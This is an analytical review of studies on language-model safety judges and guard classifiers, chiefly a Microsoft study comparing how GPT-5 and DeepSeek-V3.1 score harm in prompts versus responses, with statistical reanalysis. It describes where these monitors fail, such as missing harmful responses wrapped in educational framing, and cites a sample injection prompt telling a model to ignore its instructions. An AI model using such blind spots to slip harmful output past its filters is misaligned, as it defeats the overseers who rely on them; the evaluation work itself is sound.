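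The researchers acknowledge that the prompt labels are also inconsistent. "Malicious" means a harmful instruction in AdvBench but a prompt injection in deepset and xTRam1. Of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious, 2,658 come from deepset and xTRam1 and 520 from AdvBench. A prompt telling a model to ignore its instructions and write a poem would count as an injection, even though the poem would be harmless. The high rate of safe answers may therefore be weaker evidence of how models handle harmful requests than it seems.

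Mishra and colleagues also tested how well five classifiers could identify the harmful responses, with and without the responses as input. The table gives the AUPRC on 6,998 test pairs, where random guessing would score about 0.036.

| Classifier | As released, prompt only | As released, prompt and response | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
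| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 detector | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Given only the prompt, the released version of Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance at predicting whether the response would be harmful. It caught 73% of the cases where the response was harmful, but only 5% of the prompts it flagged led to harmful responses. It may still have judged the prompts well, because a harmful request can get a harmless answer.

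After fine-tuning, four of the five classifiers got useful information from the prompt alone, so harm in a request helps predict harm in the answer. The prompt-only results may understate how much it helps, because the researchers fine-tuned every classifier only on prompts paired with responses. Still, the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the answer will be harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

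### Whether the safety of a response is one property

Judging responses may take more than one scale, even without comparing them with prompts. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one rubric for queries and another for responses. Six language models judged whether the intent of each query was benign, dual-use or malicious. They then answered six yes-or-no questions about the response: whether it was safe, was helpful, was a refusal, explained itself, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details well. The study used 300 queries seeking advice or decisions in areas such as finance and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects, all answered by GPT-4o-mini.

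The judges' agreement varied by question. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For English responses in the violence set, alpha was 0.90 on refusal, 0.60 on safety and 0.03 on cultural sensitivity. In the advice set, it was 0.54 on explanation and −0.04 on safety. Raw agreement on safety was still 74%, because most of the judges called nearly everything safe.

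One of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 73% of the advice queries benign but most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The response rubric lists advice in regulated fields as a possible harm, and the query rubric doesn't mention it, so these two results don't by themselves show that Haiku is biased against responses. It may have applied each rubric as written, though more strictly than the other five judges, who had the same instructions.

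The six questions behave differently, but these results don't establish how many separate properties they measure. There were also no human labels for checking which judge was right.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions underlie language models' behaviour. The study, which has two authors from the UK AI Security Institute, treated 192 models as examinees and the prompts in eight safety benchmarks as test items. In a factor analysis of the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%.

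The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). An average over all eight benchmarks would hide both facts, and refusing more requests of every kind could raise a model's average.

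This is good evidence against a single safety score for models, but not much evidence about judges, because the analysis takes each benchmark's own scoring as given. The four benchmarks in the refusal factor all use language models as judges, while the two in the contextual-harm factor are the only ones scored by searching for particular strings of text. Scoring method could therefore account for some of the separation between the factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say they can't cleanly decide between two and three dimensions.

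### What the judge gets to see

A judge can give the same text different scores. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, had three models answer questions about health and personal finance, and asked OpenAI's o3 to grade the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. o3 graded each answer twice, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile it could see, with details such as income and debt. Professionals in the two fields wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

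The average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. The researchers give the example of a fitness plan with a moderate calorie deficit, which suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

In a second experiment, the users mentioned up to five facts about themselves in the prompt, so the models could adapt their answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from the judge that saw no profile.

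The researchers didn't validate o3's grades against experts. They also told it to grade for the specific user, so some drop was to be expected. The size of the drop depends on their instructions, but it occurred for all three models and both subjects.

A comparison between prompts and responses therefore has to control the information the judge receives as well as the texts it scores. The Databricks judge receives earlier turns only when it scores prompts, so if it scored responses lower, missing context could be the reason.

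It isn't obvious, though, what would count as equal information for judging prompts and responses. A response may not make sense without its prompt, but a judge that sees both may rate the response as harmful because of what the user wrote. Rao and colleagues told their human labellers not to let either text affect their judgement of the other. That instruction would be hard to follow with Mishra and colleagues' corpus, where a response counts as harmful if it complies with a malicious intent, which is usually in the prompt.

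### One scale or two

The argument for rating prompts and responses on one scale is that harm depends on the content, whether a text asks for it or contains it. WildGuard's shared list treats harm this way, as do Microsoft's definitions, which put seeking advice on violence and giving it at the same level. One scale would also justify using the same cutoff for prompts and responses and comparing a response's level with its prompt's.

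Low agreement between prompt and response labels is consistent with this view, because one scale can measure two things that are only weakly related. The temperatures inside and outside a well-heated house, for example, may have little to do with each other, but we measure both in degrees.

A better objection is that a request's harm level is a guess about its answer. A user who asks how to hurt a neighbour's dog might get one vague sentence or a detailed method. If labellers rate the request by the worst answer they can imagine, its level is an upper limit, and most real answers will fall below it even when the model complies. Models would then appear to reduce harm partly because labellers had assumed the worst answer.

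One argument for using two scales is that a prompt is harmful because of the intention it reveals, while a response is harmful because of what it lets people do. The role-specific rules in Llama Guard and GLiGuard fit this view. A foolish plan from a determined attacker might rank high as a request, while a bomb recipe that doesn't work might rank fairly low as an answer. On this view, level 2 for a prompt and level 2 for a response are not comparable.

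Some kinds of harm, though, can take the same form in a prompt and a response. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, includes a policy under which a user's message can be harmful in two ways. It can request help with something harmful, or it can be a depiction, which means the message itself contains or describes harmful content. A racial slur is the same slur whether a user or a model writes it, so it seems reasonable to put both cases on one scale. But a request for dangerous instructions lacks the information that makes the answer dangerous, so rating the two at the same level is a convention that somebody has to choose.

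None of these studies tests whether the convention is a good one. A test of configural invariance would ask the same set of questions about prompts and responses, then check whether the answers group together in the same way for both. The six questions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used for responses wouldn't work, because a prompt can't sensibly be a refusal or give enough warnings. Questions about whether a text names a target, insults a group or contains a usable method would work for both. Without such a test, any claim that a judge scores responses too low depends on a rule for when a prompt and a response are equally harmful. Labeling both with the same written scale at least makes that rule explicit.

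## Microsoft's study of 1,250 paired prompts and responses

Hu and colleagues, who work on responsible AI at Microsoft, had people label prompts and responses on one written scale, then had two language models do the same. The paper is mainly about how the level of harm changes between a user's prompt and a model's response. Its test of the judges is a smaller part, but it is the most direct evidence on how one judge labels both kinds of text with the same rubric.

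### The texts and the labels

The prompts are 1,250 short hand-written English texts in the four categories of Microsoft's scale (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The researchers chose them to cover all the harm levels, so they aren't a sample of what users normally write. People labelled 396 safe in every category and the other 854 harmful in exactly one category each.

Most of the prompts printed in the paper are statements, such as an insult to autistic people or a sentence about armour-piercing bullets. One of the few requests is for advice on how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting. Harmful statements such as slurs can be rated on the same scale whether a user or a model writes them, so the results may not apply to a judge that mostly rates requests for dangerous instructions.

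The researchers sent each prompt at random to one of two OpenAI models, 961 to GPT-5.1 and 289 to GPT-4. They gave the models no system prompt and turned off Azure's content filter. Adjusted for the prompts' harm levels, the two models' rates of harmful responses were nearly the same (11.2% and 11.8%), so it seems reasonable to pool their responses.

Professional annotators then labelled the prompts and responses independently, giving each a level from 0 to 3 in each category. If they had graded each pair together, a shocking prompt could have made a mild response look worse, or better by contrast. The annotators labelled 571 of the records twice, which can show how consistent they were, but not whether they shared a bias in grading responses.

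The annotators also had internal guidelines, which Microsoft doesn't release, with more instructions and examples than the public definitions. If the judges' rubric omitted some of this guidance, a few of the judges' "errors" may come from the omission.

### What the human labels show

When each text is scored by its highest harm level in any category, 61% of the responses were milder than their prompts, 36% were at the same level and 3% were more harmful. In 364 of the 447 pairs at the same level, both the prompt and the response were safe. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 got a milder response. Overall, 141 responses were harmful, 95 of them at the low level, 39 at medium and 7 at high.

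Very few of the safe answers were stock refusals. A search for openings like "I'm sorry, but I can't" found only 19, and the annotators rated 90% of all responses fully relevant to their prompts. The models usually addressed the subject of a harmful prompt by explaining something, suggesting a safer direction or giving reasons for a refusal. A judge therefore has to assess hundreds of safe responses about violence, sex and suicide.

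Hu and colleagues read all 40 cases in which the response was more harmful than the prompt and found two mechanisms. In "unsolicited elaboration", the model adds harmful detail that the user didn't ask for. One prompt, which the annotators labelled safe, described the thumbscrew only as a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. GPT-4's reply, which described how the plates tightened and broke the bones in the victim's fingers, got level 2 for violence.

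In "compliance escalation", the model gives a helpful answer to a prompt that is already harmful. One user wrote about enjoying silk scarves, handcuffs and ball gags, which is level 2 for sexual content. GPT-5.1 gave advice on using each item safely, such as choosing handcuffs with a quick release. The annotators rated the response level 3 because the instructions were so detailed.

Elaboration was much more common. Of the 40 cases, 32 began with a safe prompt, though none of those went above level 2.

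Either answer could appear in a museum guide or a health leaflet. They got high levels because the scale counts explicit detail, whatever its purpose. Someone who judges harm by whether a text helps a person hurt somebody would grade both answers lower, and a language model might too. So a judge can do badly in this study partly because it applies a different definition of harm from the one the annotators used.

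A quarter of the sexual prompts got a response that was harmful in the same category, compared with 7% to 11% of the prompts in the other three categories.

### Two judges with one rubric

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both graded every prompt and every response with the same rubric. Each text gets a level in four categories, so each judge made 5,000 decisions about prompts and 5,000 about responses.

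| | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people labelled harmful | 854 (17.1%) | 146 (2.9%) |
| GPT-5, macro F1 | 0.745 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, macro F1 | 0.655 | 0.363 |

These drops are large, but part of each comes from the much lower base rate for responses. Level 3 also counts for a quarter of macro F1, and people assigned it in only seven of the 5,000 response decisions. Neither judge gave a 3 to any of those seven, so each got an F1 of zero for that level. Measuring the gap at equal base rates and harm levels requires the paper's more detailed tables.

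GPT-5 was clearly a better judge of prompts than DeepSeek, but it had no advantage on responses. The two judges scored similarly on responses but flagged them at different rates. According to the counts behind the detailed tables, GPT-5 flagged 303 response decisions as harmful, 70 of them correctly. DeepSeek had a higher threshold and flagged only about 120, 47 of them correctly. GPT-5 found more of the harm, but it raised more than three false alarms for every correct flag.

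Both judges missed over half of the 146 decisions that people had labelled harmful. GPT-5 missed 76 and DeepSeek missed about 99. An operator who switched judges would get a different mix of errors but still not have a reliable filter for responses.

### Adding two examples

Hu and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting. They made six sets of examples, each with one safe and one unsafe text. Three sets used prompts and three used responses. Both judges then graded all the prompts and responses again with each set.

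If the judges simply didn't know what a harmful response looks like, the response examples should have helped most with responses. The next table gives the results on responses, averaged over the three sets of each kind. The few-shot figures are calculated from the paper's results for each category and level, so the counts are approximate. Binary F1 is based only on whether the judge called the text harmful, not on the level.

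| Judge and examples | Macro F1 | Binary F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 0.36 | 0.31 | 233 | 76 |
| GPT-5, prompts | 0.38 | 0.35 | 204 | 73 |
| GPT-5, responses | 0.38 | 0.32 | 252 | 70 |
| DeepSeek, none | 0.36 | 0.35 | 74 | 99 |
| DeepSeek, prompts | 0.38 | 0.31 | 91 | 103 |
| DeepSeek, responses | 0.39 | 0.30 | 124 | 98 |

The examples helped GPT-5 slightly but made DeepSeek worse at telling harmful responses from safe ones. DeepSeek's binary F1 fell from 0.35 to about 0.30. When the examples were responses, DeepSeek raised many more false alarms and found almost no additional harm.

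DeepSeek's macro F1 nevertheless rose because of a single response, the only one that people put at level 3 for violence. DeepSeek missed that level without examples and got it right with three of the six sets of examples. So few decisions are at level 3 that one correct label there adds about 0.04 to macro F1. Without that label, DeepSeek's average would be about 0.36 with either kind of example, the same as with none, so the increase is not evidence that examples help.

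The results also varied a lot between sets of the same kind. GPT-5's false alarms ranged from about 177 with one pair of examples to about 290 with another. Its best result on responses, a binary F1 of 0.39, came from a set of prompts, which would be surprising if its problem was a lack of example responses. But three sets of each kind are too few to conclude that prompts make better examples. Even 0.39 is far below the binary F1 of about 0.87 that GPT-5 achieved on prompts without any examples.

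The examples made little difference on prompts, where both judges were already much better. The average macro F1 changed by little more than 0.01 in either direction.

The trial used only two example texts, which can't illustrate four categories at four levels, and it doesn't rule out a benefit from twenty or two hundred. But it is evidence against the idea that a developer can fix a judge of responses by pasting in one good response and one bad one.

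### What GPT-5 got wrong

Hu and colleagues also examined all 329 response decisions in which GPT-5, prompted without examples, differed from the human labels. They found 233 false alarms, 76 misses and 20 cases in which GPT-5 detected the harm but assigned the wrong level. The level was too low in 13 of those 20 cases.

Two language models read the prompt, the response, the labels and GPT-5's stated reasons for each case, then assigned the case to one of seven patterns. They agreed on 267 cases (kappa 0.69), and a third model classified the other 62.

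| Main pattern | False alarms | Misses | Wrong level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational or explanatory framing | 89 | 63 | 3 | 155 (47.1%) |
| Harm-related words in a safe text | 143 | 0 | 0 | 143 (43.5%) |
| Unclear boundary between levels | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Safety language that hides remaining harm | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 (1.5%) |
| Overlapping harm categories | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 (1.2%) |
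| Other or unclear | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 (1.5%) |
| Harm lost in a long, mostly safe response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 flagged many safe texts because of the words they contained. For example, a refusal may name the act it declines to help with, and a supportive message may mention suicide in order to give the number of a crisis line.

Educational framing is more troublesome because it led to errors in both directions. GPT-5 flagged 89 medical, historical, fictional or similar passages that people considered safe, and it did not flag 63 that people considered harmful. Changing the flagging threshold can't fix both, since a lower one would catch some of the 63 but add to the 89. Many of the 63 may also be texts like the thumbscrew answer, where a reasonable person could agree with the judge.

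GPT-5's errors also depended on the category. Violence accounted for 118 of the 233 false alarms but only 12 of the 76 misses, while sexual content accounted for 34 of the misses and only 23 of the false alarms. GPT-5 was stricter than the annotators about violence in responses and more lenient about sexual content. If this is right, applying the same correction to every response score would make the scores less accurate in some categories.

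The empty last row is surprising because the responses are much longer than the prompts. Half of the responses exceed 1,000 characters, so one might expect GPT-5 to overlook one harmful sentence in a page of harmless ones.

But the empty row is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because each error could have only one main pattern, and a long answer that explains something would probably have been coded as explanatory. Hu and colleagues report that errors did tend to occur in longer responses. Length may well contribute to the errors even if it isn't the main pattern in any of them.

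More basically, these percentages don't establish what caused GPT-5's mistakes, because the audit covered only mistakes. Explanatory framing appears in 47% of them, but chatbots often explain things, and if the framing is equally common in correctly judged responses, it makes no difference to the error rate. Checking this would require an audit of correct decisions. An audit of the errors on prompts is also needed, because the same wording may cause errors there too. Hu and colleagues describe the coding as descriptive, not as proof of causes.

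The researchers suggest "response-specific contextual calibration", meaning that developers should adjust a judge for responses to account for the context in which harmful words appear. That seems sensible given the errors, but the study didn't test it.

### Limits of the study

The study covers 1,250 single-turn conversations in English, and Hu and colleagues say that broader conclusions need larger, multilingual collections. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 answered different prompts, so the comparison between them relies on statistical adjustment. Hu and colleagues did not test for measurement invariance or differential item functioning. They report how well each judge agrees with people on prompts and on responses, but this does not show whether a judge gives the same score to a prompt and a response that people rate at the same level.

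Other researchers can't use the original texts to fill the gap, because Microsoft keeps them private as an internal test set. The company has released the judges' instructions and summary statistics. Hu and colleagues also repeated the analysis of harm levels on public data, but with labels from a GPT-5 judge instead of people.

That replication can check whether responses still tend to be milder than prompts when the texts are different, but it can't check whether the judge is accurate. In the original data, GPT-5 flagged 303 response decisions, while people flagged 146. If it behaved the same way on the public data, it would report about twice as much harm in the responses as people would, so the models would seem to reduce harm less than they do.

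### Newer judges

OpenAI and DeepSeek have released new models since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but no later study appears to have repeated this comparison with them. Existing tests cover only one side of the comparison.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 score 200 responses with human labels. Ten of these were harmful responses that a cheaper judge had confidently passed as safe. The two newer models each caught only one of the ten, the same one. In a group of less clear-cut responses, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones. It also flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Because these are difficult cases, we can't use the rates to judge how the models would do on ordinary responses. The results do suggest that newer judges still make both kinds of error that Hu and colleagues found.

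*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, to recheck the harmfulness labels for 300 requests. The model agreed closely with the study's main judge (kappa = 0.88), but both are language models, so they may share the same mistakes.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a fault, possibly relevant here, in a guard model trained specifically for responses. Its developers paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, so that only the response determined the right label. The first version of the guard handled just 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so there was little need for the guard to use the rest of the text. After more training on 106,043 responses designed to correct this, its average F1 on six benchmarks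 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, and its false positives fell by 38%.

A judge with this tendency would do very badly on Microsoft's pairs, where nearly nine in ten harmful prompts have safe responses. A general-purpose model could show the same tendency whenever its instructions include the user's prompt along with the response. Matched pairs would be a simple way to test for it.

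## How much of the gap remains after matching on base rate and harm level

GPT-5's F1 for separating harmful texts from safe ones is 0.87 on Microsoft's prompts and 0.31 on the responses. Even a judge that treated prompts and responses identically would show some gap, because few of the responses are harmful and most of the harmful ones are mild. Hu and colleagues don't separate these effects from the judge's own behaviour, but their appendices give precision and recall for every category and harm level, which is enough to recover most of the counts. For example, GPT-5 gave the right level to 65.8% of the 120 prompts that people rated as low-level hate, so the count must be 79. The calculations below do not appear in the paper.

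### Equal base rates

People labelled 854 of the 5,000 prompt decisions harmful, but only 146 of the 5,000 response decisions.

GPT-5 flagged 172 of the 4,146 safe prompt decisions (4.1%) and 233 of the 4,854 safe response decisions (4.8%), so it treated safe texts in the two roles almost alike. The big difference is in recall. GPT-5 caught 783 of the 854 harmful prompt decisions (0.917) and 70 of the 146 harmful response decisions (0.479).

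*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives equations for calculating how many errors a classifier would make at any base rate. The number of harmful texts it catches is the total number of texts times the base rate times recall. The number of false alarms is the total number of texts times the share that are safe times the false-positive rate. The last column of the table applies these equations to GPT-5's responses.

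| GPT-5 | Prompts | Responses | Responses at the prompts' base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 783 | 70 | 409 |
| Harmful and missed | 71 | 76 | 445 |
| Safe but flagged | 172 | 233 | 199 |
| Precision | 82% | 23% | 67% |
| Recall | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Raising the base rate of the responses to that of the prompts closes 0.25 of the 0.55 gap in F1, or 45%. Lowering the base rate of the prompts to that of the responses is equally valid, and closes 56%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the same two calculations give 24% and 73%. Because the result depends on which base rate is adjusted, F1 is a poor measure for dividing the gap into shares, and it is safer to use recall and the false-positive rate directly.

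### Threshold or discrimination

A judge can miss harm because it needs a lot of evidence before it flags a text, or because it can't tell harmful texts from safe ones. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates these two causes. It assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm. The amounts for safe texts form one bell curve, and those for harmful texts form another with a higher average. The judge flags every text whose evidence exceeds its threshold.

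The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the formula

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. A judge that guesses has a d-prime of 0.

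| Judge and role | Recall | False-positive rate | d-prime | Threshold, measured from the average safe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompts | 0.917 | 4.1% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, responses | 0.479 | 4.8% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompts | 0.863 | 5.3% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, responses | 0.322 | 1.5% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

GPT-5's threshold is in the same place for prompts and responses, relative to the safe texts in each. Its recall is lower on responses because it distinguishes harmful texts from safe ones less well there. The same is true of DeepSeek, which also requires more evidence to flag a response than a prompt. If DeepSeek accepted as many false alarms on responses as GPT-5, its recall would be about 0.51, slightly above GPT-5's. The two judges are therefore about equally good at recognising harm in responses and differ mainly in their thresholds.

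Researchers usually report the threshold as c, its distance from the midpoint between the two curves. By this measure, GPT-5's threshold for flagging responses becomes much higher (c rises from 0.17 to 0.86), but only because the midpoint has moved closer to the safe texts.

These values assume that both curves are equally wide, but the curve for harmful prompts is probably wider because those prompts range from mild to extreme. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that doesn't assume equal widths. Fitting it requires several points per judge, such as one for each level of confidence, and a single pair of error rates provides only one.

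The safe prompts and safe responses also differ in difficulty. In the self-harm category, GPT-5 raised false alarms on 5 of 1,144 safe prompts and 43 of 1,232 safe responses, eight times the rate. People labelled 106 prompts in this category harmful, so those prompts aren't in the safe set. But 94 of them got safe replies, which count as safe responses even though many presumably discuss suicide. The safe responses therefore include many more borderline texts.

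The harmful texts also differ in severity. Of the 146 decisions on harmful responses, 68% involve low-level harm and 5% involve high-level harm. Of the 854 decisions on harmful prompts, 28% involve low-level harm and 40% involve high-level harm. Mild harm is harder to tell from no harm, so d-prime would be lower on responses even if a judge measured harm the same way in both.

### Equal harm levels

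The next step is to compare only prompts and responses that people rated at the same harm level. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly that level.

| Human level | GPT-5, prompts | GPT-5, responses | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompts | DeepSeek-V3.1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 138 of 236 (58%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | 118 of 236 (50%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Medium | 198 of 274 (72%) | 19 of 39 (49%) | 165 of 274 (60%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
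| High | 281 of 344 (82%) | 0 of 7 | 227 of 344 (66%) | 0 of 7 |

Both judges agree with people less often on responses than on prompts at every harm level. But the mix of categories differs between the two. Half of the low-level prompts are about hate, compared with a third of the low-level responses, and GPT-5 judges hate better than sexual content. The Mantel-Haenszel test can adjust for this if each category is a separate stratum. Here are GPT-5's results at the low level.

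| Category | Prompts, right level | Prompts, wrong level | Responses, right level | Responses, wrong level | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 79 | 41 | 18 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Sexual | 17 | 21 | 4 | 25 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 23 | 30 | 5 | 17 | 2.6 |
| Self-harm | 19 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 7.9 |

At the same human level and in the same category, GPT-5's odds of giving the right level are almost three times as high for a prompt as for a response (common odds ratio 25.09 / 8.63 = 2.9). The 95% interval is 1.7 to 4.9, calculated as if all the decisions were independent, which is not quite right because each response answers one of the prompts. For DeepSeek, the ratio is 3.0, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.2.

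GPT-5's ratio is equivalent to a delta of −2.5 on the scale that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses for exam questions. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) places a question in the most serious class, C, if the absolute value of its delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. GPT-5's result meets both conditions. ETS allows a class C question in a test only if the test can't do without it and a second reviewer agrees that the cause isn't bias.

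At the medium level, GPT-5's common odds ratio is 2.6, but with only 39 responses the interval runs from 1.2 to 5.5. In the violence category, however, GPT-5 did better on responses than on prompts, giving the right level to 9 of the 10 medium responses and 57 of the 71 medium prompts (80%). Its result on responses is weak evidence of accuracy, because it rated 111 responses as medium violence and was wrong about 102 of them. A judge that assigns a level this often will match most of the texts that belong there. DeepSeek did worse on responses than on prompts, getting 4 of the 10 responses and 52 of the 71 prompts right.

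### From exact levels to flags

Agreement on the exact level is a crude measure because it doesn't separate scores that are too low from scores that are too high, and an operator cares much more about scores that are too low. It would be more useful to know how often GPT-5 flagged low-level texts at all, whatever level it gave them. The paper doesn't report this rate, but its totals confine it to a narrow range.

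GPT-5 flagged 70 harmful response decisions, rating the harm level correctly in 50 and too high in 7. Any low-level response it flagged must be in one of these two groups, with at most 31 in the first and 7 in the second, so it flagged at most 38 of the 100 low-level responses. It missed 71 harmful prompt decisions. Even if all of them were low-level, it still flagged 165 of the 236 low-level prompts.

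GPT-5 therefore flagged at least 70% of the low-level prompts and at most 38% of the low-level responses. Stratifying by category and choosing the unknown counts that minimize the bias gives a common odds ratio for a flag of 3.3 (interval 2.0 to 5.5). When GPT-5 got the level of a low-level response wrong, it nearly always rated the response safe, whereas it graded at least 27 of the low-level prompts too high.

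By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 flagged between 32 and 39 of the 46 responses that people rated as medium or high harm (70% to 85%), compared with at least 89% of such prompts. Between 62 and 69 of its 76 misses on responses were texts that people rated as low harm. For an operator who only wants to block medium and high harm, the overall recall of 0.48 therefore understates how well GPT-5 does on responses.

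These limits also give a rough estimate of how much of the original gap remains. GPT-5 caught 48% of the 146 harmful response decisions. If it had flagged responses at the rates it applied to prompts of the same category and harm level, it would have caught at least 113, or 78%. For DeepSeek, the figures are 32% and at least 64%.

The base rate accounts for 0.25 of GPT-5's 0.55 gap in F1, and the milder harm in the responses accounts for at most 0.08. At least 0.22 remains, or two-fifths of the gap. Adjusting at the responses' base rate instead leaves about a third of the gap.

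The two judges also seem to have different kinds of bias. DeepSeek flags fewer responses than prompts among both safe and low-level texts, which looks like a higher threshold for responses. GPT-5 flags slightly more responses than prompts among safe texts but far fewer among low-level ones, the pattern expected if its flag rate rises less steeply with harm for responses (nonuniform DIF).

### Other explanations for the difference

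Zieky points out that DIF isn't proof of bias, because the matching is always imperfect. On a test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions, matching people on their total scores mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Matching on harm level has a similar weakness. A prompt that expresses hostility and a response that explains how a weapon works may both be level 1 for violence, but the difference in content could strongly affect the judge's output.

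Prompts and responses at the low harm level may also differ in how harmful they are, since that level combines raw levels 2 and 3 and the prompts may be mostly at 3. DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, discusses how groups matched on an observed score can still differ on the true trait, which produces false findings of differential item functioning (DIF). Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, report that the Mantel-Haenszel test can produce such false findings. The risk arises when the groups differ on the trait, as Microsoft's prompts and responses do.

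Prompts and responses also differ in length, with medians of 95 and 1,004 characters. No prompt is longer than 500 characters, while four-fifths of the responses are. A judge that handles long texts badly would produce the same results as one that handles responses badly, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two where the lengths don't overlap. Microsoft could use its private data to compare the prompts with the shortest fifth of the responses, but only about 29 of those roughly 256 responses would be harmful at the overall rate.

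### Errors in the human labels

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct, which Foody shows can be misleading when harm is rare. In one example, a classifier has a true recall of 0.80, a tenth of the cases are positive, and the reference labels are 90% accurate. Out of 1,000 cases, the labels mark 90 of the 100 positive cases as positive, along with 90 of the 900 negative cases. Half of the cases labeled positive are therefore negative, and the classifier's apparent recall drops to 0.50. By the same arithmetic, an equally good classifier would have an apparent recall of 0.68 if 30% of the cases were positive.

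Microsoft's data could contain a milder version of this. Suppose the annotators wrongly labeled 1.2% of the safe decisions as low-level, in both roles, and GPT-5's mistakes were independent of theirs. Then about 60 of the 100 responses labeled low-level would actually be safe, compared with about 50 of the 236 prompts. Among the texts that really were low-level, GPT-5 would have given the right level to about 74% of the prompts and 72% of the responses, so almost none of the difference at the low level would remain.

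This doesn't mean it happened. If the judge and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both react to alarming words, Foody's simulations suggest the opposite error, and GPT-5 would be worse than it looks. The medium level is also less exposed to annotator error, since an annotator would have to mistake a safe text for a moderately harmful one. But 39 responses at that level are too few to support the argument on their own.

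Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 records and settled disagreements by consensus with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators then labelled the other 679 records using the resulting guidance. More than half of the labels therefore depend on one person's judgment of where harm begins, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed.

Other studies report different levels of agreement on responses. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), also at Microsoft, had four people with experience of disability judge texts about disability. They agreed fairly well when rating how harmful 175 prompts were on a scale from 1 to 5 (alpha 0.63). Two of the four then labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of only 0.31. They disagreed on 143 responses, and a fifth person judged 57 of those harmful. The two figures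 come from different scales and statistics, so they don't show that responses are harder to judge than prompts. But a kappa of 0.31 is far too low to treat a single annotator's label as the truth.

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), by contrast, 17 people rated the harm in responses on a five-point scale and agreed well (alpha 0.80). Agreement probably depends on the subject, since Kim and colleagues found the least agreement about pity and the most about physical harm and stereotyping.

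Agreement also depends on the level of harm. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Only 7 of Microsoft's 146 harmful response decisions are at the top level, so nearly all of the evidence about responses comes from texts that reasonable people might rate differently.

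Random annotation mistakes can be estimated, but it would be worse if the annotators applied the scale differently to prompts and responses. They may have held a company's chatbot to a higher standard than an anonymous user and given its answers a higher harm level for the same content. A judge that ignored whether a text was a prompt or a response would then seem too lenient towards responses. The annotators labelled the harm in each prompt and response independently, but they also scored how relevant each response was to its prompt, so they must have read the two together at some point.

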